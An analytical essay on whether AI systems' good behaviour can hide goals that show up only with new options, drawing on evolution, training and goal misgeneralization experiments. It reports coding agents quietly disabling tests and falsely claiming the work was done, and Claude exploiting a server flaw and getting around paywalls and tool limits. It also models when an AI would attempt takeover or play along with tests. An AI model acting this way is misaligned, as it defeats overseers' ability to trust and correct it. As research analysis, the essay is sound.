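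The blogger Alice Liu tested whether the aliens' dish was any good. In *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025), she describes buying a jar of bear fat and serving it with honey and salt, on bread and crackers, at a gathering of bloggers called Inkhaven. The Loop (2025), a magazine made there, reprinted the account. About ten people tried the food, and six filled in a survey. The six gave both the bear fat and ice cream an average of 8.5 out of 10. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one rated them equally.

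Six ratings are too few to show that the two foods are equally good. The difference between the two scores varied so much from person to person that a 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from 2.2 points in favour of bear fat to 2.2 points in favour of ice cream. The tasters had also chosen to come, so they may have been unusually fond of odd food. Some may have enjoyed the novelty, and they were comparing the bear fat in front of them, served with expensive honey and salt, to their memory of ice cream.

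Yudkowsky suspected that some of his admirers were determined to prove him wrong. Liu had also used rendered fat, which is heated and purified, because raw fat can carry parasites. She rated the snack only a 6 or 7 herself.

The result is still some evidence that the aliens had the direction right. If people had no taste for fat with honey and salt, six of them would be unlikely to rate it 7 or higher. *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* acknowledges that the result does not show the aliens could have predicted which treat would be in every supermarket.

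### Explaining ice cream afterwards

Several people who discussed the tasting online thought that aliens could have predicted ice cream fairly well with more effort. Bears are hard to farm because they are dangerous, breed slowly and don't live in herds. They also eat some meat, so producing their fat takes more energy, since roughly nine-tenths of the energy is lost at each step up a food chain. A cow lives on grass and gives milk for years without being killed. Sugar cane supplies more sugar than wild bees do.

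Digestion and safety may matter too. Many people feel sick after eating a lot of pure fat. The fat in cream is easier to digest because it is in tiny droplets mixed with water. People also have good reason to be wary of raw fat from a wild animal.

These explanations are plausible, but they are easy to come up with because everyone already knows the answer. If supermarkets sold frozen lard with honey, someone could explain that pigs are easy to farm, lard keeps well and honey is the oldest sweetener. Yet lard with honey is not a popular dessert, even though it would avoid most of the problems with bears. A fairer test would be to tell people the climate, animals and crops of a place they knew nothing about and ask them to predict its favourite treat before looking it up.

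A rough count shows how much such facts might help. Suppose the aliens know that people will want something sweet, fatty and salty, and can think of 5 sources of sugar, 10 of fat and 4 textures. These combine into 200 possible treats, so a random guess has a 1 in 200 chance of being right. If the aliens work out that people can produce only 2 of the sugars and 3 of the fats in bulk, 24 treats remain and the chance rises to 1 in 24. They would probably still name the wrong treat, but they would be right about the kind of thing people eat.

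An observer with the same knowledge could arrive at a different food elsewhere. Akutaq, an Arctic dessert of whipped fat, often with berries, is closer to the aliens' guess than ice cream is. The most popular treat in a country may depend on local animals, trade and fashion as much as on taste.

Sweeteners are a better test of forecasts made in advance, because chemists had a commercial reason to find them. Chemists could easily predict that people would want something sweet without calories, but not which molecules would taste sweet. They found saccharin, cyclamate, aspartame and sucralose by accident, when somebody tasted a chemical from another project.

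One commenter noticed a further problem with the bear fat example. If people like bear fat and eat ice cream only because bears are hard to farm, having more options would make the aliens' forecast more accurate. According to the argument from contraception and sweeteners, behaviour should instead become stranger as options increase. But people who could make any food they liked might go beyond bear fat and design something that neither the aliens nor anyone else had thought of.

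### What each observer could say about contraception

An observer among foragers would see that they do not welcome every birth. In 1955 the anthropologist George Devereux compiled reports on about 400 preindustrial societies and found that abortion was widespread. Some of these societies did not forage, and the reports varied greatly in quality. Nancy Howell, who studied the !Kung foragers of the Kalahari in the late 1960s, recorded six infanticides in 500 births.

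The !Kung women she studied had an average of 4.7 children, about four years apart. These long gaps are weaker evidence of a wish to avoid births than abortion and infanticide are. Melvin Konner and Carol Worthman reported in 1980 that !Kung mothers breastfed several times an hour, which can suppress ovulation without anyone intending it. People who choose abortion or infanticide accept danger or grief to avoid raising a child.

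Avoiding a birth can still increase fitness. Suppose a woman can bear children for 20 years. If she has one every two years and 30% survive, she raises three of her ten children on average. If she has one every four years and 70% survive, she raises 3.5 of her five. A safe contraceptive might help her raise more children by letting her avoid a dangerous pregnancy and save her strength for the children she already has.

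The onlooker could therefore predict that some couples would use contraception to avoid a badly timed birth, but this does not establish that they would raise fewer children in total. An onlooker who saw only couples having sex and raising babies, and knew nothing about infanticide or abortion, would have much less reason to expect couples to use contraception this way.

A physiologist would know that attraction and pleasure lead people to have sex, and that neither depends on conception. They could predict with some confidence that people would still want sex if something prevented conception without spoiling the pleasure. This response was easier to predict than the response to ice cream, because people already had sex when they couldn't conceive, such as during pregnancy and after menopause.

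The Austrian physiologist Ludwig Haberlandt predicted hormonal contraception decades before the pill went on sale. In 1921 he reported that he had made rabbits temporarily infertile by implanting ovaries from pregnant animals. He proposed that hormones could do the same for women. Unlike Yudkowsky's aliens, however, he lived among people who already wanted contraception, and he was trying to invent it.

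An observer who understood sexual desire and hormones could not have predicted from these alone how many children people would want. He would also have needed to know whom they would copy. Using a general rule that people copy the prestigious, he might have predicted larger families in a society where the rich had many children.

An experimenter could give contraceptives to a group of foragers. A long enough trial would show whether these people used them to space births or to have fewer children, but not necessarily what their descendants would do.

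| Observer | Would people depart from fitness? | In what direction? | With what object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onlooker | Uncertain, since avoiding some births can raise fitness | Sex without a badly timed birth | Little basis for a guess |
| Physiologist | Likely, if contraception is easy and births are costly | Sex without conception, but not necessarily small families | Sometimes, as with Haberlandt |
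| Experimenter | Yes, if a long trial finds fewer surviving descendants | Whatever the people in the trial use it for | Only an object that someone can already make or imitate |

### Which forecast a safety decision needs

Kriska and colleagues saw no mayflies mating or laying eggs over the lighter, rougher patches of the road, so an engineer who wants to protect mayflies could try a lighter, rougher surface. The engineer only needs to know that mayflies are more attracted to darker, smoother surfaces, and doesn't have to foresee every object that might attract them.

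Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar is true of AI. According to AI Frontiers, they treat losing control of a superhuman AI as an "easy call", even though much else about the future is hard to predict. *Book review* recounts their comparison with an ice cube in hot water, which will predictably melt although nobody can predict the path of each molecule.

That forecast works because physics determines the direction regardless of the molecules' paths. The ice cream example gives no comparable reason to expect a disaster. The aliens didn't predict ice cream, but they were roughly right about the direction. An alien who knew dentistry could also have predicted tooth decay without knowing which dessert would cause it.

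Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people need an AI to have a quite specific goal. If only one in 200 possible goals would be good for people, someone who can't predict the AI's goal should expect a bad one. Being unable to predict it would be much less alarming if half of the possible goals were tolerable. The ice cream example doesn't show what share of goals would be acceptable, so their conclusion needs a separate argument that the share is small.

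How much a developer needs to know also depends on how much they would lose by taking the precaution. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI system will behave differently when it gets new options, and that a harmful change would cause a loss of 100 units. Testing the system in a safe setting would use up 1 unit and catch any harmful change. The test is worthwhile if more than 2% of possible changes are harmful, because at 2% the expected loss without it is 0.5 × 0.02 × 100 = 1 unit. Abandoning the system might mean losing 40 units, so it would be worthwhile only if more than 80% were harmful.

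A forecast that some departure is likely can therefore justify a simple test, even if the developer knows very little about the direction of the departure. A more demanding precaution needs better evidence about the direction and size of the harm, unless the possible harm is so large that even a small chance of it is enough. A developer who relies on a list of forbidden actions has to predict the specific things the system will pursue. Otherwise the list could miss them, much as an alien's ban on bear fat would have missed the foods humans came to prefer.

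## Natural selection compared with AI training

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers score the outputs by how well they match what the developers want. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this many times.

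Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with natural selection because both can produce a capable mind that nobody designed. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes them as saying that engineers failed to craft AI but succeeded in growing it, and warning that "You don't get what you train for." Premise 5, that an AI system's good behaviour may hide its goals, depends on this comparison. Critics have listed many differences between selection and training, but a difference weakens the premise only if it makes hidden goals less likely or easier to find.

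### Editing genes and editing a network

Natural selection can change an animal's brain only by changing its genes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, or about 30,000 for each letter, so genes can't specify the connections one by one. Instead, genes build a brain that learns. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every parameter of a network directly.

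Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that this difference undermines the analogy. They liken selection to training an algorithm that then trains a network. That network may well have quirks that nobody could predict from the outer algorithm's objective, but those quirks are little evidence about a network that developers train directly. They think human learning is a closer comparison to AI training, because it also changes the connections that produce behaviour. For example, if everyone around a child believes that lending money at interest is immoral, the child will very probably grow up to believe it.

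Learning can also have results that nobody intended. Brazilian soap operas seem to have led some viewers to have fewer children, although the government had no policy of reducing births. The comparison with human learning therefore makes AI training look more predictable than evolution, but not fully predictable.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a similar argument against Soares's prediction that AI systems' competence will suddenly extend further than their good conduct. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which natural selection makes one. Pope argues that what other animals learn is lost when they die, but human culture preserves some of what people learn. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

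Pope thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. To repeat that sudden growth, an AI developer would have to give an inner learner billions of times more computing than the process that shapes it, and leave it unsupervised. One machine-learning method he cites used 10 to 40 times more computing for the inner learning, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner learning.

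He also objects to treating the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. Each person learns from birth in their own surroundings, so a forager and an office worker are more like two AI systems trained separately on different data, and their different behavior is unsurprising.

This objection fits small families well, since people seem to have learned to want them. It fits sweeteners less well, because a person can taste sucralose for the first time at forty and like it immediately. Many of the American couples who started using the pill in the 1960s had also grown up without it. In both cases, the same people who had done most of their learning without an option later encountered it, which is the situation premise 5 describes.

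### Is human evolution still evidence?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Pope that if human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years and most people consciously tried to spread their genes, that would have been reassuring about AI. He argued that what actually happened must therefore be at least slightly worrying.

Mowshowitz is right about the direction of the effect, but the effect could be very small. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI systems will end up with goals their developers did not want. If humans' departure from fitness is 1.2 times as likely if AI has this problem as if it doesn't, Bayes' rule raises the 30% to 34%. If it is five times as likely, the 30% rises to 68%. Pope's account of the mechanism amounts to an argument that this ratio is close to 1.

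Mowshowitz also thinks the point about separate training should worry developers. If a learner's goals depend heavily on its data and circumstances, each new AI system, trained on new data with new methods, may have different goals from the last.

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit disputes the history Pope relies on. Animals have many ways to pass on information besides genes, including imitation, conditions in the womb, and changes to their surroundings such as beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. Young monkeys should therefore be able to copy a great deal from their parents. If passing on more learning was as valuable as Pope supposes, it is odd that other species didn't do more of it.

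Kulveit suggests that human ancestors may already have had enough capacity to copy, and then found something more specific that started cultural evolution. He imagines a world in which repeating exactly the right 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Little would happen until somebody found the spell, and then everything would change at once. Jacob Cannell, another participant in the debate, answered that without symbolic language, none of the animals' channels could carry much general knowledge about the world.

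Kulveit shares Pope's doubts about drawing strong conclusions from human evolution. He disagrees with Pope mostly about how suddenly an AI system's abilities can grow, and less about what the system would want. The speed of that growth affects how much warning developers would get before the system had new options.

### Whether fitness is a target

Kaj Sotala objects to the common statement that evolution "optimises for fitness". He argues that selection favours particular traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them. When soot darkened English cities, selection favoured dark peppered moths, and when the air became cleaner it favoured pale ones. Fitter moths spread in both periods, but the colour that made them fitter had changed. Huttegger, Rubin and Zollman (2019) use the theory of measurement to examine a related question, what it means to call fitness a measure of reproductive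 success.

Some bacteria are a more extreme example because their own success reverses the selection. Suppose that making an antidote reduces a bacterium's offspring by 1%, and making the poison reduces them by another 2%. When their rivals lack the antidote, bacteria that make both spread by killing them. Once every survivor has the antidote, the poison is useless, and bacteria that stop making it have 2% more offspring. When none make the poison, those that also stop making the antidote have another 1% more. The population is then vulnerable again, and bacteria that make the poison can return.

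Sotala concludes that human minds never had one steady target to adopt as a goal. A developer who rewards the same thing throughout training should be more likely to produce a system that has it as a goal.

One commenter replied that reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding its actions, has shifting targets too. A system learning the board game Go may start with a crude tactic that beats weak opponents, then have to abandon it as its opponents improve. Sotala answered that the system is still rewarded for winning. The bacteria are more like a Go player whose teacher starts rewarding it for losing. This distinction is less clear for a chatbot, whose developers may want it to be helpful, honest and cautious at once and may change the balance between these.

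Even if the training target never changed, that would not establish what the system wants. A trainer could reward the forager a thousand times for choosing honey over figs and still not know whether the forager was after sweetness or energy. Sotala's objection removes one reason why a trained mind might not share its trainer's aim, but it does not resolve this ambiguity.

The same commenter argued that the analogy works as long as drives are abstract enough to leave the choice of action to reasoning. Curiosity, fear of death and concern for others led people to find out which plants were edible, and much later to eradicate smallpox. An observer who saw only the actions might think a new motive had appeared. Sotala accepted that old drives can lead to new behaviour, but pointed out that ancient people would have understood the wish to end a disease. If an AI system's values carried over to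 new situations in that way, people would generally be pleased.

Another commenter pointed out that hardly any men seek to donate to sperm banks, even though a donor can have hundreds of children with little effort, which would multiply most men's fitness more than a hundredfold. Sotala replied that selection never favoured using sperm banks because there were none in the ancestral environment. That explains the behaviour, but it also implies that most men do not have fitness as a goal, since a man with that goal would realise that donating would increase his fitness.

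### What developers can do that selection cannot

In his 2025 criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher William MacAskill accepted that training does not automatically produce the intended behaviour in new situations. But he considered evolution a poor guide to how hard the problem is, because no one designed evolved creatures to pursue fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers are trying to make AI systems that behave well in them.

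MacAskill lists several advantages developers have over natural selection. They can watch a system in a very wide range of situations, including ones they design to make it fail. They can shape its behaviour in finer detail and look inside it to a limited extent. They can also train against a general desire to gain power or multiply, which natural selection strongly favours.

The researcher Jeremy Gillen replied that MacAskill had misunderstood the purpose of the analogy. On Gillen's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use it to show that the link between training and motives is complicated even within a single training run. Their pessimism also depends on the claims that developers will miss some of the complications and be unable to fix others, and that the worst ones may appear only after an AI system has reflected on its values or built a successor. Inspecting and retraining a system are parts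 of the wider development process, so they do not make the link itself simpler.

A critic of this reply said that the book never carefully separates a training run from the rest of development, and that very few readers would infer that distinction. If the analogy covers only the automatic training run, Yudkowsky and Soares need to explain what happens when people look at the results and make changes. Gillen thought readers could work this out once they accepted that odd goals are hard to detect from behaviour and that corrections often fail to carry over to new situations.

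Gillen's distinction is useful whether or not the book makes it. Suppose that 20% of newly trained systems have a harmful hidden goal, that testing finds 90% of these, and that inspection independently finds half of the rest. Then 1% of all systems would have a harmful goal that both checks missed. So the advantages MacAskill describes can matter a great deal even if training is as unpredictable as evolution. But both detection rates are guesses, and Gillen's additional claims are reasons to doubt them. Both rates could be close to zero for a goal that emerges only after a system builds its successor.

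### Selective breeding

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection because breeders decide what to select for. He expects that if people had bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, those humans would have been friendly and correctable across the range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of them kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until humans were far more capable than they are today.

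A staff member at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, speaking personally, answered that selection controls only the qualities being selected for. Tigers can be bright orange because their main prey, such as deer, have trouble telling orange from green, though the colour stands out to animals that see the difference. Breeders can miss things even though they start with a familiar animal. People who bred pugs and bulldogs for their appearance also gave them breathing problems. AI systems could vary in many more ways that nobody thinks to check.

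Another participant objected that training still constrains the unchecked qualities, because gradient descent tends to find simple functions that fit its data and developers can supply billions of examples of what they want. Developers have trained language models to write perfect English, whereas nobody could breed a dog to speak it. The staff member agreed that the tendency towards simplicity is real but doubted that it is strong enough to solve the problem. The participant acknowledged that the simplest function could still be one that developers don't want.

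Breeding is a better comparison than natural selection for how much control developers have, and it supports a more tentative conclusion than Yudkowsky and Soares draw. It is less helpful for understanding what happens when an AI becomes more powerful than its developers, since no breeder has had to deal with an animal that became more powerful than the breeder.

### Eight billion people

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell argues that human evolution succeeded by the only standard that matters, reproductive success. There are about 8 billion people and between 100,000 and 300,000 chimpanzees, so humans outnumber them by at least 25,000 to one. He adds that if intelligent species tended to lose interest in reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of earlier civilisations that died out this way, but they have found none.

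As a commenter pointed out, the missing ruins are weak evidence because intelligent species may be rare. Cannell himself notes that if human ancestors had stopped reproducing, nobody would be here to discuss it.

The population figures are harder to dismiss, but critics dispute that they measure what selection favours. Selection within a species favours genes that become more common than their rivals, even if the species suffers. Suppose that a proportion f of animals carry a gene that makes them more competitive but harms everyone around them:

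offspring of an animal without the gene = 1.1 − 0.3f

offspring of an animal with the gene = 1.2 − 0.3f

Carriers always leave 0.1 more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until every animal has it. The population grows by about 10% a generation when almost no animals carry the gene, but shrinks by 10% a generation once they all do. Selection has then succeeded completely as measured by the gene's share of the population, even though it is failing as measured by the number of animals.

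Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans are an evolutionary success by any reasonable definition. His critics said that selection between species is far weaker, and that people clearly do not do all they can to spread their own genes.

The large population Cannell cites is evidence about results so far. It doesn't answer Soares's earlier point that people would not choose to give up the other things they value for fitness.

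The dispute became clearer when Cannell said he hoped people would eventually move beyond biology and depend less on DNA. A critic replied that this hope was an example of misalignment with evolution. Cannell answered that other kinds of evolution would continue, with information taking over from genes. Evolution's record so far fits both a measure that counts DNA molecules and one that counts copied information. But if people ever copied their minds into computers and gave up their bodies, the outcome would be a total failure on the first measure and perhaps a great success on the second.

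*Have we really forsaken natural selection* takes the broadest view, in which selection favours whatever tends to exist, and finds humans surprisingly well aligned with it. But this standard is so easy to meet that a machine that replaced humanity and lasted for a billion years would meet it too. Developers want something much more specific, so humanity's success at existing gives them little reassurance.

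### Knowing what the trainer wants

Nobody had the concept of genetic fitness for most of human history, so selection could hardly have made people pursue it by strengthening an idea they already had. Language models can discuss kindness, honesty and their developers' intentions. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used* treats this as the most important difference between evolution and AI training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on people's ratings.)

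The essay's proposal assumes that training strengthens whatever process inside the model produced the rewarded answer. If developers first get a model to write as a very kind person would and then reward its kind answers, training may strengthen the model's existing representation of kindness rather than creating a new motive.

The essay also warns that a very capable model might give kind answers because it has worked out that they will please its developers. Rewarding those answers would strengthen that reasoning and whatever goal lay behind it. The essay therefore recommends instilling the right motives before the model is capable enough to reason this way.

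A commenter replied that early humans did have a concept that would have served selection nearly as well, since they could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours'. Selection still left people with a mixture of motives, such as finding children endearing, wanting respect and enjoying comfort. The commenter felt somewhat happier imagining a couple of grandchildren than none, but less happy imagining a hundred.

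This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a mind will adopt an aim just because it can understand it, but it is weaker as a prediction about AI. For selection to strengthen a wish for grandchildren, genes would have to affect that particular wish through all the steps between a gene and an adult's plans. The commenter accepted that there are far fewer steps between a network's parameters and its concepts, but still expected training to produce imperfect substitutes for the intended goal, perhaps slightly better than the ones people have for fitness.

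Another commenter's example of such a substitute was the goal of getting users to rate the model's answers as kind. A model with this goal could act very differently from a truly kind one if it were able to deceive its users or take control from them.

### How greater power changes the choice

A system whose goal is good ratings has to be helpful as long as helpfulness is the only way to get them. Most changes of environment don't affect this. A system that encounters a new language or an unfamiliar subject still has to help the user. Greater power can remove the need to be helpful by giving the system another way to get good ratings.

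One participant in the discussion of Gillen's reply used this to distinguish human history from an ordinary change of surroundings. People went from a world they could barely alter to one they could alter a great deal, so they naturally found better ways to satisfy their preferences. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* similarly argued that the more an AI system can invent technology and reshape the world, the more opportunities it has to satisfy its own goal without satisfying its developers' goal.

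An agent's power also affects which new options appear. People made sweeteners and contraceptives because they wanted what these provide, whereas moths had no part in making lamps. An agent that can create its own options will tend to create those that suit its actual goals. Suppose one possible plan in 10,000 would serve an agent's goal much better than cooperating, but harm its developers' interests. An agent that can consider only 20 plans has a 0.2% chance of finding at least one such plan, while one that can consider 30,000 has a 95% chance.

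This is a good reason to expect more power to matter, but the biological evidence for it comes almost entirely from humans. Most of the animals in evolutionary traps met something that people had made or moved. Their mistakes support the more general point that old responses can go wrong in new conditions. In the experiments where rats chose company over drugs, adding an option made their behaviour less harmful.

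### Testing options that are too large to offer

More power can also enlarge the reward for misbehaving. Suppose an AI system values its developers' approval, but also cares slightly about controlling computing resources:

value = approval + 0.02 × resources

| Approved choice | Forbidden choice | Values | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 approval | 50 resources | 10 against 1 | Behaves well |
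| 10 approval | 400 resources | 10 against 8 | Behaves well |
| 10 approval | 1,000 resources | 10 against 20 | Misbehaves |
| 0.5 approval | 50 resources | 0.5 against 1 | Misbehaves |

The system behaves well in every test where the approved choice is worth 10 and the forbidden one offers fewer than 500 resources. Its interest in resources is present throughout these tests but too weak to change its choices. An observer who gradually increased the offer to 400 resources and stopped there would expect the system to keep behaving well.

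The last row shows that developers can sometimes discover the goal behind the largest temptation without offering it, by making the approved choice less attractive. This works only if the system's interest in resources grows steadily with the amount, as it does in the formula. A person who would never steal £50 might still be tempted to steal £1 billion, and no test with small sums would reveal that.

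The system must also believe the offer for the test to work. The participant who described the growth in human power compared gradual tests to checking a general's loyalty by giving him one battalion at a time. The alternative is to trick the general into thinking he can seize power. Nobody could test how a person would behave as emperor of the galaxy, because no sane person would believe the offer. An AI system that recognised a false opportunity might behave well to keep its chance of a real one.

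Yudkowsky and Soares therefore separate the time before an AI system could defeat humanity from the time after it. Developers can test ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work in the second. Barnett and colleagues object that there is a large range in between. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through similar stages, during which developers could observe and correct problems.

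Collier likewise argues in *More Was Possible* that developers will have more than one chance if AI progress is continuous. She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares must assume a sudden jump in AI ability to justify their certainty, and notes that their book barely defends this assumption. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't depend on a jump.

Suppose an AI system gets 10 units of value from behaving well, 20 from a successful takeover and nothing from a failed one. It should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is above 50%. If that chance rises slowly from 1% to 49%, the system will behave well the whole time, so slow progress alone gives no warning that it might later attempt a takeover.

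But other systems might want different things or judge their chances badly. A system that valued a successful takeover at 200 would try when its chance of success was just above 5%, and it would usually fail. Developers could learn from such early attempts if the systems that made them were similar enough to the more patient ones. They would learn less if the most capable systems were also the best at judging when to wait.

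If the objections based on genes, shifting targets and knowledge of the trainer's aims are right, developers have a better chance of giving a system the intended goal, leaving less for a new option to reveal. The 0.02 in the table would then be closer to zero. But the objections don't make the largest options any easier to test, and even a very small number could matter if the resources were large enough. Barnett and colleagues would therefore need training to be extremely accurate, or the system's interest in resources to level off.

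Cannell's objection is more relevant, because humans gained enormous power and their genes still did well. But that power was spread over many people who wanted different things, and many of them wanted children. Cannell has said that an AI system that suddenly took over the world would be better compared to a single medieval person who did so by magic. He estimated a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would score reasonably well on genetic fitness, and acknowledged that this still left a high risk of disaster.

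Wide testing, one of MacAskill's points, helps only as far as developers can make an option safe and believable. Looking inside the system avoids this limit, because it could in principle reveal an interest in resources without developers having to offer any. But this method would have to detect a weight as small as the one in the table, and distinguish wanting resources from knowing what they are for.

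## What AI systems have done with new inputs and new options

Arguments about how closely training resembles natural selection can only suggest what a trained system will do with new inputs or options, but researchers can also test this directly. The best-known experiment of this kind used a simple video game.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by picking up a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the network still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

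In the training levels, seeking the coin and going right led to the same actions, just as seeking sweetness and seeking energy led the forager to the same choices. The researchers call the result goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Like Hubinger and colleagues, they compare it to human evolution.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the system much better at going for it. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that a system trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level went on to collect them anywhere. The mistake was therefore easy to correct once someone had thought of moving the coin.

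### A goal or a habit of going right?

The system might have had the goal of reaching the end wall, or only a habit of moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the player pass through the wall. A system with the goal of reaching the wall should have stopped there or come back. The system went through and kept going all 114 times it reached the wall.

A second part of the system estimated how much reward was coming. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. This part had learned to respond to the wall and the other part to a direction, so the system may not have had a single goal.

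A maze experiment by the same researchers is better evidence of a goal. They trained a system to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the system still went to the corner. The mazes differed, so it had to find a new route each time rather than move in one fixed direction. The system had finished learning before the cheese moved, so this case fits the idea of an exposed hidden goal better than most of the animal cases do. But the researchers ran only half of the usual test for a goal, because they did not also make the corner less valuable to the system, the way psychologists made sugar less valuable to rats.

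In another maze, the system earned its reward by reaching a yellow line. The researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, a choice much like the one with red doors that Hubinger and colleagues had imagined. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Its training had rewarded colour and shape equally, so an observer who knew only the rewards could not have predicted this preference.

### Inputs that models prefer to ordinary ones

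Language models have a counterpart to the gull chicks' striped rod. Richard Ren and colleagues describe it in *AI Wellbeing* (2026), published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. They showed models pairs of conversations, presented as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They used the answers to calculate a score for each kind of conversation, with zero separating good from bad. Creative and intellectual work scored 1.32, coding 0.70, tedious tasks −0.33, and attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules −1.63.

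Ren and colleagues then searched for inputs that models prefer as strongly as possible, which they call euphorics. One is a list of pleasant things, including warm sunlight, fresh bread and the laughter of children. Others are images that look like noise to people but that models describe as showing kittens or a laughing baby. The researchers selected these inputs only for winning comparisons, but the inputs also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness and made their replies more cheerful, without reducing their abilities. In some contrived comparisons, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life.

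The text is rather like bear fat with honey. It combines things that people already describe as pleasant, so an observer could have guessed its general character. The images are more like the hidden preferences of simple networks, because nobody could have picked them out by eye. Both the text and the images came from a deliberate search, so, like cuckoo calls, they are weak evidence about how often a model would meet such an input by chance.

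The choice over a human life is less alarming than it sounds because the model was answering a hypothetical question. To learn whether a model would neglect someone in danger in order to read about warm bread, researchers would have to put it in a situation where it could act.

### What the comparisons measure

A count of pecks does not show whether a gull chick takes the rod for food or for a parent. In *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the philosopher Iwan Williams makes a similar objection to the claim that these comparisons measure something like pleasure. Williams reviews this study and two others and accepts that the models have internal states that vary systematically with what they read. But those states could be preferences, judgements about what is good, or part of playing a character. Asking a model which conversation made it happier presupposes that it can be happy, and may prompt it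 to answer as a happy or unhappy character would.

One of the other studies somewhat supports the role-play explanation. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same internal patterns to represent its own apparent emotions, its users' emotions and those of fictional characters. Williams does not think this rules out something like pleasure, since human brains may also reuse some of the same machinery in this way. He concludes that the question is wide open.

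Premise 5 doesn't depend on whether models feel pleasure, since a model with a strong preference for certain inputs could cause trouble either way. Role-play matters more, because a preference that belongs to a character may change when the model plays a different one. Williams cites work by Gilg and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences did change with the character.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that Ren and colleagues' concept of wellbeing is too broad to be useful for safety, and proposes tying it to how well a model is doing relative to its goals. Researchers would first have to identify those goals, which the comparisons do not do.

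### Do models act on the preferences they state?

Ren and colleagues also asked models to rate each conversation from 1 to 7. According to Williams, the average correlation between these ratings and the comparisons was 0.47 across 42 models, so one measure accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in the other. The two agreed more closely in more capable models. But both measures rely on models' answers to questions, and a model could answer consistently without acting accordingly.

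The researchers gave models a tool for ending a conversation. Models used it more in conversations that scored badly, though this relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams points out that a model may have learned that certain topics are inappropriate, which would lead it both to end those conversations and to call them unpleasant. The researchers did not test whether models would prolong conversations that scored well.

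Gilg and colleagues had models choose which task to do. They found an internal pattern that tracked these choices, and strengthening it could make one model choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. This is better evidence that something inside the model drives its choices. However, the method had no effect on a larger model, and removing the pattern left ordinary choices almost unchanged, so the pattern is at most part of the mechanism.

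What AI systems say and what they do can also differ in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In some of the worst cases, an agent reasoned that it should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it. Another agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and reported that it had converted the tests. A model's statements about how it should behave are therefore an unreliable guide to what it will do when a task becomes difficult.

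### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what Claude did with access to real websites and servers. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

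These cases occurred during ordinary tasks such as searching the web and collecting data, according to PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary of the report (2026). In most of them, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence". "Most" refers only to the cases Anthropic found and grouped together, so it does not show how often Claude does this in general.

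This tendency could stay hidden as long as a permitted route is open. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 10 to finishing a task and 0 to stopping, and subtracts a penalty c for breaking a restriction. While a permitted route is open, the agent can get 10 by following the rules, so it behaves well whether c is 2 or 50. If that route closes, the agent must choose between 10 − c and 0. An agent with a penalty of 2 then breaks the restriction, while one with a penalty of 50 stops. Observers who saw only tasks with an open route would have no evidence about c.

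Internet access gave Claude new ways to finish a task, but losing the permitted way seems to have mattered at least as much. The rats in the drug experiments likewise behaved worst when they had lost the chance to be with other rats.

Working around an obstacle to reach the same result suggests a goal. If Claude had one here, it was probably to finish the task, which is hardly a hidden goal since developers train agents to finish tasks. The new situation revealed how little weight some restrictions had against that goal. The behaviour could also be an extended habit, because an agent that has often succeeded by trying another method after an error may treat a paywall as one more error. Researchers could help separate these explanations by telling the agent halfway through that nobody needs the data any more. An agent with the goal of finishing a useful task should then stop trying to get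 past the paywall.

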